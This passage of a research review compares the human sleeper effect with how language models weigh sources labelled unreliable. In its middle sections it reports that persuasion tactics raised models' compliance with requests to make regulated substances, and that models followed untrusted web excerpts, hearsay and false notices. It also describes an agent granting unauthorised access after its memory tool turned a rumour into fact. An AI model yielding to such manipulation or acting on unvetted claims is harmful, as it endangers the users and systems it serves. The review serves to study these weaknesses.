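This suggests a way to test whether the explanation for people also applies to models, or whether a simpler one is enough. After a model accepts an argument, researchers could leave one of three texts of equal length in its context: its own reasoning, its conclusion repeated many times, or padding. They could then add several hours' worth of unrelated work and ask about the subject again. If the connections between ideas matter, as they are supposed to in people, the reasoning should preserve the stance best. If only the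 amount of relevant text matters, the repeated conclusion might work just as well.

### Authority and reasoning models

The two-route theory also predicts that cues matter less to a recipient that thinks more. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether familiar social tactics still work on models that reason before answering. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for instructions to make six regulated substances, using seven tactics in turn. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone. In the authority test, for example, the model played a chemistry student who got the same question from either Marie Curie or a stranger.

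Across 126,000 conversations, the tactics raised the compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. Authority raised it from 25% to 35%, and a request from the student's sister, rather than a stranger, raised it from 23% to 45%. Neither Curie's name nor a family tie is a good reason to give out such instructions, so these are cues in the theory's sense. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, as in "The user is trying to butter me up", but reasoning didn't make them immune to these cues.

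It is less certain whether reasoning weakened the cues. In an earlier study by the same team, the tactics raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, more than twice the increase in the newer models. But that model was older, and the researchers had asked it to insult the user, which was an easier request. Running the same model on the same requests with its reasoning on and off would give a much clearer answer.

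Meincke and colleagues measured compliance only in the immediate reply, so the 10-point effect of authority could vanish by the next request. It could also last even if Curie's name had no further influence on the model. In the test of commitment, complying with a milder request first raised compliance with the main one from 47% to 83%. If a famous name gets a model to comply with a milder request, that reply may then make it more likely to comply with later ones.

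## Source discounting and the sleeper effect in people

A discounting cue is information that gives people a reason to disbelieve a message, such as the name of a distrusted author or an editor's note saying that the conclusion is false. Its effect may not last. In some experiments, people dismissed a message when they first read it but agreed with it more several weeks later, although nobody had given them new arguments. Psychologists call this delayed rise in agreement the sleeper effect. They accepted it for about two decades before they began to question it in the 1970s.

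### The army film

In early 1943, the US Army showed recruits *The Battle of Britain*, a film meant to raise their confidence in their British allies. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks later. *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986) reports that some opinions of the British had improved significantly more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's group named this the sleeper effect in a 1949 book and suggested four explanations. The most influential was that soldiers at first suspected the film was propaganda, but later remembered its message and forgot where they had heard it.

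The evidence was thin. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, object that the rise appeared on only some of the opinion questions, and that the 1949 book gave no way to predict which. If researchers ask enough questions, a few answers will rise by chance. All the soldiers who saw the film also got it from the same source, so the study couldn't show whether distrust contributed to the delay.

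### Trusted and distrusted sources

Hovland's next study, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), compared sources directly. Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students articles on four controversial subjects and varied the source named at the end. For example, they attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately after reading and four weeks later.

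The table covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which opinion had moved towards the article since the first session, minus the percentage in which it had moved away.

| Subject | Trusted source, at once → four weeks | Distrusted source, at once → four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | 36 → 20 | 0 → 14 |
| Steel shortage | 23 → 11 | −4 → 12 |
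| Antihistamines | 23 → 16 | 13 → 20 |
| Future of cinemas | 13 → 3 | 17 → 10 |
| All four | 23 → 12 | 7 → 14 |

After four weeks, the articles had about the same effect whether students thought they came from a trusted or a distrusted source. The source hadn't affected how much students learned, either. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 82% after a distrusted one, and four weeks later the figures were 65% and 67%. Distrust of the source evidently just made students less willing to accept the articles.

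However, the rise for distrusted sources was small, a net nine cases out of 122, and Gillig and Greenwald note that it wasn't statistically significant. There was no rise for the article on cinemas. Its distrusted source, a film-gossip columnist, persuaded students at least as well as *Fortune* magazine did, so there was no discounting to wear off.

Two years later, Kelman and Hovland tested the effect of reminding people of the source. According to Gillig and Greenwald, the difference between trusted and distrusted sources had faded after a few weeks, but a reminder of the message and its source restored it.

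### Absolute and relative sleeper effects

In an unpublished review from 1971, the psychologist Thomas Cook pointed out that researchers were using one name for two results. In an absolute sleeper effect, agreement with the discounted message rises over time. In a relative sleeper effect, the gap in agreement between messages from trusted and distrusted sources narrows, which can happen even if agreement with the discounted message doesn't rise. These invented scores, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), show the difference.

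| | Straight after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 50 |
| Trusted source | 70 | 60 |
| Distrusted source, relative effect | 56 | 56 |
| Distrusted source, absolute effect | 50 | 58 |
| Distrusted source, backfire wearing off | 42 | 50 |

In the relative case, the gap shrinks from 14 points to 4 only because the trusted source has lost influence. The discounting cue still keeps agreement at 56. In the absolute case, the cue has stopped working, and people who weren't persuaded at first have become more favourable.

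The last row also rises by 8 points, but there the message put people off at first and never persuaded them. Researchers can recognise this only by comparing the scores with those of a group that received no message. The comparison also helps them rule out general drift. If the no-message group had also risen from 50 to 58, they couldn't attribute the rise in the absolute case to the message.

Cook concluded that, by this standard, the Yale experiments had shown only a relative effect. Greenwald and colleagues think confirmation bias helped hide the problem, because researchers had redefined the effect in a way that protected their preferred explanation.

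### Seven failures

Gillig and Greenwald wanted to use the sleeper effect to study how people reject persuasion, but couldn't produce it in any of seven experiments with 656 participants. The participants watched a videotaped message that argued against the widespread use of penicillin, against annual medical check-ups or for huge doses of vitamin C. In the first two experiments, the distrusted source was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In the others, participants heard that the message wasn't necessarily factual.

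Agreement with the discounted messages barely changed over 10 to 14 days. The experiments were large enough for a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on the 15-point scale. Agreement did rise after the vitamin C message, but it started and ended below that of people who hadn't heard the message, as in the backfire row of the table.

The first three experiments produced a relative effect, in which the trusted source lost influence while the distrusted source stayed about level, but only among participants who hadn't heard counter-arguments beforehand. Gillig and Greenwald found that about three quarters of the recent textbooks on their shelves described the sleeper effect as established. They concluded that "if the sleeper effect is alive, we do not know where it is living."

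### Finding the effect

Four years later, Gruder and colleagues (1978) found an absolute sleeper effect in two experiments, reported in *Empirical Tests of the Absolute Sleeper Effect Predicted from the Discounting Cue Hypothesis*. They argued that earlier researchers hadn't made sure both that the message was persuasive and that the cue cancelled its effect. Their participants read an article, usually one against the four-day working week, and underlined its main points. Most then read a note saying that the conclusion was false. To provoke resistance, some versions of the article also included pushy phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe".

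The table gives the results in standard deviations, as Kumkale and Albarracín calculated them. The first column of figures compares readers with people who received no message.

| Article and cue | Effect straight after | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Four-day week, note | −0.01 | +0.44 |
| Turning at a red light, note | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Note that didn't restate the conclusion | 0.40 | +0.05 |
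| Pushy phrases only | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Note that restated the conclusion | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Pushy phrases and restating note | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Pushy phrases and non-restating note | 0.07 | +0.44 |

Agreement rose most where the cue had cancelled the article's initial effect, and hardly at all where the article had persuaded people despite the cue. Some of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. If a group happens to give unusually low ratings at first, its next ratings will probably be higher, which looks like delayed persuasion. Kumkale and Albarracín found the same relation across 26 data sets and concede that it is "perhaps a statistical necessity".

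Repeating the experiment with the cue chosen in advance avoids most of this problem. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) did this in the last of 17 experiments, in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*. The team included Greenwald, whose own searches for the effect had failed. They had noticed that Gruder and colleagues presented the cue after the message, whereas most earlier experimenters presented it before, so they tested both orders.

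In the first 16 experiments, participants read many short messages about products or policies on a computer and gave their opinions within the same session. Four of the 13 tests with the cue after the message showed a significant rise, compared with one of the 13 with the cue before or alongside it. The effects were weak and unreliable. The average standardised trend was 0.065 upwards with the cue after the message and 0.016 downwards otherwise, and the downward trend could easily be due to chance.

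The 17th experiment used the article on the four-day week and the strongest cue from the 1978 study. Six weeks later, interviewers phoned the participants for what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Agreement had risen by 0.30 standard deviations among those who read the editor's note after the article and fallen slightly among those who read the note first. It had dropped significantly among people who read the article with no discounting cue, so the rise wasn't a general drift in opinion.

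In some of the computer experiments, participants who had just rated how trustworthy the source was discounted messages even from trusted sources, and their agreement then showed signs of rising. Pratkanis and colleagues suggest that the question drew attention to the attempt at persuasion. Asking people whether they trust someone may therefore make them more suspicious, even if they answer yes.

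### Three explanations

The oldest explanation of the sleeper effect is that people forget the source sooner than the message. Hovland and Weiss tested this by asking students to name the source of each article. After four weeks, 55% of those who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it, compared with 77% of those who had agreed with such a source from the start. The first group remembered the source less often, but still too often for simple forgetting to explain the effect.

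Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation, in which people still know that they read the submarine article in *Pravda* but no longer think of the newspaper when someone asks them about submarines. A reminder of the source should restore the discounting, as Kelman and Hovland found. But a reminder would also work on someone who had forgotten the source completely, so their result doesn't distinguish dissociation from forgetting. It also doesn't show that agreement with a discounted message rises over time.

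Pratkanis and colleagues explain the effect by differential decay. They treat the message and the cue as two opposing influences that both fade, with the cue fading faster. Suppose a message raises agreement by 20 points and loses half its effect every six weeks, while the cue lowers agreement by 20 points and loses half its effect every week. After t weeks, the combined effect is

20 · 2^(−t/6) − 20 · 2^(−t)

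This starts at zero, reaches about 12 points after three weeks and falls to 5 after twelve. Agreement rises for a while even though neither influence gets stronger.

The main evidence for differential decay over dissociation comes from the order of message and cue. If dissociation is right and the link between them in memory weakens with time, agreement should rise whichever came first. Differential decay predicts a rise mainly when the cue comes last. People who already distrust the source are more likely to argue with the message as they read and to remember the two together, whereas people who learn about the source afterwards have already taken in the arguments. An earlier experiment by Miller and Campbell fits differential decay. When people heard two opposing messages in quick succession, the second had more influence initially, but the first had more later.

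This evidence isn't decisive, because a supporter of dissociation could say that a late cue is only loosely attached to the message, as Pratkanis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Their data are also consistent with forgetting, since only 8.4% of participants in the 17th experiment could recall what the editor's note said. Across 11 data sets, Kumkale and Albarracín found smaller sleeper effects where more people remembered the cue. But people who can't recall a note unaided may still recognise it, so poor recall doesn't prove that the memory is gone.

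A sharper test would be to ask people who wrote the article, without telling them, just before asking for their opinion:

- If forgetting explains the effect, those whose agreement has risen should mostly be unable to answer.
- If dissociation explains it, many should be able to answer, and doing so should make them discount the article again.
- If differential decay explains it, people could name the source correctly and still agree with the article.

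### The effect across experiments

Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis covers 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, agreement with discounted messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations. People who had received no message shifted by the same amount, so the meta-analysis found no absolute sleeper effect overall. It did find a relative effect, because agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations.

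The size of the effect varied widely between experiments. When the cue came last, agreement rose by 0.24 to 0.26 if participants had read the message more than once, if the subject mattered to them or if they already knew a lot about it. Without these conditions, it rose by only 0.05 to 0.11. When the cue came first, the change was between −0.06 and 0.02 regardless of the other conditions. This agrees with the two-route theory of persuasion, which had predicted a sleeper effect only in people who think about the message and learn of the cue afterwards. In one experiment on a car advertisement, agreement rose by 0.59 in participants told to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments. It fell by 0.26 in those not given these instructions, though that fall could be chance.

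The typical study had only about 27 people in each group that received a discounting cue, too few to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably. The best results are also from only ten data sets, which combined a late cue with a subject that mattered to the participants. All ten come from three reports, and eight used the article on the four-day week. When Gruder and colleagues tried the article about turning at a red light, agreement didn't rise, but the cue had also failed to cancel the initial effect. Kumkale and Albarracín's conclusions held when they excluded the experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, but that check still included the 1978 experiments that used the same four-day week article.

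The type of cue seems to matter too. Persuasion later rose by 0.22 when a note said the message was false, compared with 0.02 when the source was distrusted. Part of the difference arises because all the notes came after the message, but when a distrusted source was also identified after the message, the rise was still only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.21. The evidence for a sleeper effect is fairly good for explicit corrections and weak for distrusted speakers, although distrust of the speaker was the original explanation for the army film's delayed effect.

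### Later studies

Later research casts doubt on the rule about order. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, Partisanship Persisted*, studied warnings on false news headlines and expected a warning shown before the headline to prevent a sleeper effect. When the warning came first, belief in the headlines still rose over two weeks, though by less than when the warning appeared with the headline. However, a headline contains little or no argument. People may have come to believe the false ones partly because they looked familiar, which isn't the process the older theories describe.

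Albarracín and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by pairing weak arguments with a credible source. According to the Illinois News Bureau, such a message can become more influential over time, as long as the source stays credible. The researchers also varied whether people focused on the source or the arguments. They attribute the ordinary sleeper effect to people focusing on the arguments and treating the source as an afterthought. If so, information about a source doesn't always fade faster than the message, and what people paid attention to may matter more than whether the information was about the source or part of the message.

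Some memory researchers now design experiments around the fading of source effects. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, participants spent 45 minutes doing sums, taking reasoning tests and reading *The Great Gatsby* before the final questions, so that the immediate effect of a source's credibility would disappear. This design relies only on the relative sleeper effect, which has always been easier to produce.

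### What a genuine sleeper effect requires

A sleeper effect requires the message to persuade people when it appears without the cue, and some of that persuasion to last until the delayed test. Researchers can check both with a group that reads only the message. In the 17th experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues, that group's agreement after six weeks was too low for a sleeper effect, according to the test Gruder and colleagues had proposed. A sleeper effect still appeared, but the group's average was imprecise enough that its true agreement could easily have been high enough to allow one.

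The discounting cue has to suppress the message at first without making it backfire, and it is hard to strengthen either the message or the cue without weakening the other. When Pratkanis and colleagues asked participants to write down the best argument in each message, the messages became more persuasive, but the cue stopped working and no significant sleeper effect appeared. Longer messages caused the same problem. The researchers got strong discounting again only after adding several screens of warnings about unreliable sources. Agreement then rose over the shorter delays but fell again over the longer ones.

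The cue should normally come after the message, but *Detecting and Explaining the Sleeper Effect* (Hannah and Sternthal, 1984) reports an exception. In two of its data sets, agreement rose by 0.82 and 1.13 standard deviations even though the cue came first. Shortly before measuring attitudes, Hannah and Sternthal asked participants several questions about the message and the cue, which Kumkale and Albarracín think made participants pay close attention to both. The two estimates are very imprecise, but they suggest that a late cue helps mainly by letting people take in the arguments, and that other methods can do the same.

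Finally, the cue has to lose its effect while the message keeps some of its own. A longer delay doesn't guarantee this, because people forget arguments as well as sources. Kumkale and Albarracín found no relation between the length of the delay and the size of the sleeper effect. Being reminded of the cue can also restore its effect. A reader who has come to agree with the article on the four-day week would probably start to doubt it again after rereading the editor's note.

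## Whether models discount sources they are told are unreliable

A sleeper effect requires the model to discount the source at first. If a model follows a source labelled unreliable as readily as a reliable one, the source has no lost influence to regain later. The experiments below test models while the label is still in the context.

### How much a label should matter

Suppose a question has four options, and a predictor picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If D is the right answer, the predictor names D with probability r. If another option is right, it names D with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, someone who hears the predictor name D should multiply the odds of D against the other options by

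r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.9, the multiplier is 27. A model that gave D a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should raise that to 27 to 4, or about 87%. At r = 0.25, the predictor does no better than guessing, so the multiplier is 1 and D should stay at 20%. Below r = 0.25, the hint is evidence against D. A predictor that is right 5% of the time has a multiplier of 0.16, which lowers D to about 4%, and one that is always wrong rules D out.

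This standard assumes that the model believes the description of the predictor, and that the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to its own.

### Hints from professors, dogs and liars

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models with this standard. The hint told the model which option the predictor had chosen, how accurate the predictor was, and that it chose a wrong option at random when it erred. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. The researchers ran each of 200 questions many times with and without the hint to estimate how much it changed the odds that the model would choose the named option. The multipliers below are calculated from the average change in log-odds.

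| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 15 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |
| 100% | no limit | 8.2 | 82 |

Both models moved towards the option the predictor named, even when the prompt described the predictor as always wrong. Qwen multiplied the odds of the named option by 15 when the predictor was described as no better than chance, which would raise an option from 20% to 79% when it should stay at 20%. Qwen's adjustment was about right when the stated accuracy was 95%, so its main error was failing to discount bad predictors. Gemma hardly used the stated accuracy at all.

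This is partly excusable, because people don't usually mention a prediction unless they think it is worth something, so a model might reasonably doubt that the predictor is useless. But that doubt can't justify moving towards an option that the prompt has in effect ruled out. Both models moved away from an option when told that a professor thought it was *not* the answer, so they weren't simply drawn to any letter they had just read.

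In the main experiment, the hint was one sentence, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", with no stated accuracy. A dog's opinion multiplied the odds by about 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma. By the formula above, those multipliers would be right for a source with an accuracy of 79% or 73%. A professor's opinion multiplied the odds by about 47 and 31, which would be right for accuracies of 94% and 91%. The models sensibly gave the professor more weight than the dog, but they gave both far too much.

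Descriptions in words reduced the hint's influence more than percentages did. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the multiplier fell to about 1.5 in both models. That is much lower than for the dog, but still above 1 when it should have been below. Responses also varied a lot around the average. In some of the written reasoning, the model rejected the suggestion as a lie, and in some it treated the suggestion as an instruction it had to obey.

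Guo and colleagues also put the hints in a mock web page, with or without a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model shouldn't rely on the answer in it. The warning cut the multiplier for the professor from 39 to 6 in Qwen and from 37 to 8 in Gemma. Of their tests, this one is most like the editor's note in the human experiments, although the warning came before the excerpt rather than after it.

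Training may explain why these models follow hints that carry no information. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny network on artificial questions with hints from an informative source and a worthless one, and the network learned to ignore the worthless one. When they then rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer regardless of source, it began to follow the worthless source too, though less than the informative one. Developers who reward chatbots for agreeing with users could accidentally produce the same result, but the experiment shows only that this is possible.

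### Stated reliability in larger models

Larger models differ widely in how they respond to stated reliability. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages. They then repeated each question with a claim that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option.

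| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

The number of options varied between questions, so chance accuracy is no longer 25%. With K options, the multiplier becomes (K − 1)r / (1 − r). On a question with ten options, a source that is right 20% of the time does twice as well as guessing, and its multiplier is 2.25. The multiplier rises to 9 for a source that is right 50% of the time and to 81 at 90%.

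By this standard, switching to the wrong answer can be reasonable. If a model gives its own answer a 50% chance and the named option 5%, it should keep its answer after hearing from the 20% source (5 × 2.25 = 11.25, which is less than 50) and, narrowly, after hearing from the 50% source (5 × 9 = 45). It should switch after hearing from the 90% source (5 × 81 = 405). The models got only about half the questions right without a hint, so they were unsure of many answers, and a good reasoner would have switched much more often at 90% than at 20%.

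Gemma discounted sources it was told were unreliable, and Claude did so to a lesser extent. GPT-5.4 rarely followed any of these sources, which could mean that it was confident in its answers or that it gives little weight to claims without evidence. Qwen followed the source described as least reliable about as often as the one described as most reliable. Ravikiran and Vohra don't report how often the models switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so the smallest figures in the table could be noise.

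Gemma-4-31B used stated reliability far better than the tiny Gemma that Guo and colleagues tested. Its larger size may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different questions and wording, and Ravikiran and Vohra turned off written reasoning where they could.

A vaguer label produces a small discount in most recent models. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was, then gave them a new fact that made it more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The new fact began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". On average, estimates moved 16 to 29 points in the right direction, depending on the set-up. They moved 2 to 9 points less with "Someone said that" in 13 of 15 set-ups, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1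 Sol. An unnamed speaker isn't necessarily unreliable, so we can't tell how large this discount should be. In several set-ups, hearsay also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction, so part of the gap may reflect confusion rather than caution.

### Recognizing a good source without relying on it

A model might ignore a source's record because it can't tell which source is better. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this explanation with fictional disputes in which two observers disagree about, say, where an object is. Later checks had confirmed seven of one observer's last eight reports, but only four of the other's. The researchers asked in one request which observer had the better record, and in another which report the evidence supported. Then they swapped the records and changed nothing else.

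If those records reflect the observers' true accuracy and only two answers are possible, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the better observer's report. A model that always picks the likelier answer should therefore switch answers in every dispute when the records are swapped. The last column shows how far the swap shifted the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
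|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All eight models could identify the more reliable observer, but the three Qwen models almost never used this information. Their few identification errors don't explain this, since the effect for Qwen3.5-27B was still only 0.7 points in disputes where it had identified the better observer both before and after the swap. It relied instead on other features, including the order of the text, and tended to favour the last report. GPT-5.4 also gave little weight to the records, but its answers depended heavily on whether agreeing reports came from separate observations or repeated the same one.

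These results are surprisingly similar to those of Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, given how different the tasks were. In both, Qwen models and GPT-5.4 barely responded to a source's reliability, and Claude models responded moderately.

Recognizing a reliable source and relying on it are separate abilities. To answer "Which observer has the better record?", a model only has to look at the records and compare two numbers. The wording of "Where is the object?" matches the reports about the object, and the records don't mention it. To use the records here, the model has to take the extra step of comparing them and using the result to choose between conflicting reports. Nothing in the way a model predicts text guarantees that it will take this step just because it can answer the first question.

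An experiment on three Qwen models supports this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source made little further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout, although the rule changed how the model treated reports that came from the same observation.

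Other studies have found the same gap with less artificial material. In the 2026 study *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models could often spot an impossible statistic when they saw it by itself. When the study placed the statistic among four competing sources, the models picked the source that used it as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time. They usually endorsed that source even when their written reasoning questioned the number.

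*Beyond Belief* (2026) tested whether models' credibility ratings predict their actions. Five models rated the credibility of false notices, then received a user's request and simulated tools for acting on each notice. The four open-weight models carried out 93% to 99% of the requests, and their ratings had no significant relation to what they did. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every request that involved passwords or payments, but it carried out 48% of those about logistics, despite giving those notices low ratings. It seems to have refused requests because the actions were obviously dangerous, not because it distrusted the notices.

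### Newspapers, governments and strangers

Real documents rarely state how often their source is right, so a model has to judge reliability from the source's name. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation. They measured how much adding invented sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users.

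But models may rank a source low without discounting it. All 13 models preferred a table with any of these sources to one marked "No source available", so even an unknown social media account made a claim more convincing. By this measure, removing the account's name would weaken the claim, whereas a sleeper effect requires removing it to strengthen the claim. The comparison isn't quite neutral, though, because the "No source available" label may itself make a claim less convincing.

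Repetition overrode the models' ranking of sources. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models came to prefer it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 points, even though the second copy added no evidence. Naming two social media users above a single copy shifted preferences by only 6 points, so the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

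The models in that study chose between invented sources of different kinds, whereas Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used 132 real news sites with published reliability scores. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of the sites had given a different figure. The models revised their answers more for the more reliable of two sites barely more often than chance would predict. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, but both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at resisting figures that were further from the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. Some simple instructions helped, including asking a model to rate the site before revising its answer, much as restating the facts had helped the larger Qwen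 models.

### Being told to ignore a document

In 2025, many leading models repeated information from an untrustworthy document even when instructed not to. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models a question about an invented subject, such as the budget of a fictional government agency. The only document with an answer was a piece of fan fiction, a post in the style of the forum 4chan or an unattributed rant. The models were instructed to disregard sources that weren't clearly trustworthy and to say "I don't know" if they had nothing better. GPT-4o and o3 gave the document's answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still repeated 37% of the answers from 4chan and 71% of those from fan fiction.

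The same models did far better when a reliable document gave a different answer. When that document came from an encyclopedia or the *New York Times*, the unreliable source misled o3 in no more than 8% of cases. GPT-4o went wrong in 10% to 34% of cases, depending on the pair of sources. The models could therefore use a label to choose between two documents but not to reject the only one they had. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that this happens because models train on text with no record of where it came from, and so get little practice at treating sources differently.

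All these models are well out of date, so their scores shouldn't be taken as a guide to how models of late 2026 would score. The distinction still matters for the newer results, because Zhang and colleagues tested only choices between two sources. GPT-6 Sol responded perfectly when the sources' records were swapped, but that doesn't show it would reject a single unreliable report when there is no competing one.

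### Which models leave room for a rebound

A rebound can't be larger than the initial discount. Gemma-4-31B shows the clearest discount. In most trials it followed a source with a stated accuracy of 90%, but it almost never followed one with a stated accuracy of 20%, although only the number had changed. This resembles the successful human experiments with the editor's note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6 and Grok 4.3 probably discount unreliable sources too, if they treat a single source as they treat one of a pair.

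GPT-5.4 and the Qwen models between 27 and 32 billion parameters discount a source little or not at all when a label states its track record. They might discount it more if the label were blunter, since even the tiny Qwen that followed a predictor described as always wrong discounted most of a hint from a malicious actor.

Even if a model discounts a hint labeled unreliable, the hint's influence will rise later only if the label fades faster than the hint. But the two often share a sentence, so added text should dilute them about equally, and a question that draws the model's attention back to the hint will tend to draw it back to the label as well.

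## What happens when a summary or memory drops the source

A claim and a warning about its source tend to fade together while both stay in the context. A summary or memory note, however, can keep the claim and drop the warning. In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), an agent reads that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and its memory tool stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026". A later step uses that note to give Alice access she was never meant to have.

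The agent first reads the remark with the words "someone said" attached. A language model then rewrites it, either to compact a full context or to pick out facts for persistent memory. From then on, the agent reads the rewritten note instead of the original. In a later session, the software retrieves the note because it matches the new task and loads it into the context, and the agent acts on it. Kwon calls this failure factwashing. Nothing in the note marks it as hearsay, and a check for false statements could miss this because the note might be true.

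Summaries have to be short, so words like "someone said" are easy to cut. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that an agent compacts its context before the next request arrives, so the summary can't be tailored to it. The summarizing model can't predict that a later decision will depend on who said Alice was promoted. Each later summary builds on the previous one, so lost details stay lost. Memory tools are also prone to dropping caveats because they are designed to extract facts. The standard instruction that Kwon tested calls for "short standalone statements" that a later agent can rely on, which encourages the model to state a rumour as a fact even when there is plenty of room for the caveat.

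### How often the caveat disappears

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on remarks about Alice's promotion. Both turned the remarks into confident facts every time. For example, mem0 turned the aside "Alice made admin last Friday" into "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". A third store, which kept each message word for word, never did this.

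The contrast between 100% and 0% is less impressive than it looks. A note counted as rewritten if it gave Alice's clearance without a word such as "said" or "noted" to show that someone had reported it. The word-for-word store put "user:" in front of each message, which counted as attribution, so it was bound to score 0%. The remarks also contained hardly any doubt for the products to remove. One was "Just confirming Alice now has admin access after the reorg." The test therefore shows that the products drop the speaker, but provides little evidence about whether they drop hedges.

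Kwon's other tests gave more mixed results for hedges. A third product, Zep, never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in 12 attempts, but it turned a rumour into one in 11 of 12 attempts. It also kept the original message alongside the new fact. In *FACTWASH*, an automatic checker flagged 5 of the 8 notes that mem0 had made from hedged hearsay, though about a quarter of the checker's flags on real notes are false alarms.

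Summaries are also more likely to lose caveats when the length limit is very tight. In Kwon (2026), *Explicit, Not Longer*, the strongest model kept every caveat when it had a reasonable amount of space. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words, with the caveat on the claim of interest in brackets, it kept the claim with its caveat in 21% of trials, stated it as fact without the caveat in 28%, and dropped it in 52% (figures are rounded). More than half of the claims that survived had lost their caveat. Putting the caveat in its own labelled field helped.

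The 52% also matters, because a claim that disappears from memory can't influence anything. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in long programming tasks that came with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but such rules often exist only in the conversation, as warnings about a source usually do.

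All the notes about Alice were artificial. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) looked at 391 naturally produced memories and found that the history contradicted or failed to support 78 of them, or 20%. That 20% includes errors of every kind, so the share that lost only a source or a hedge must be smaller.

### Confidence and source

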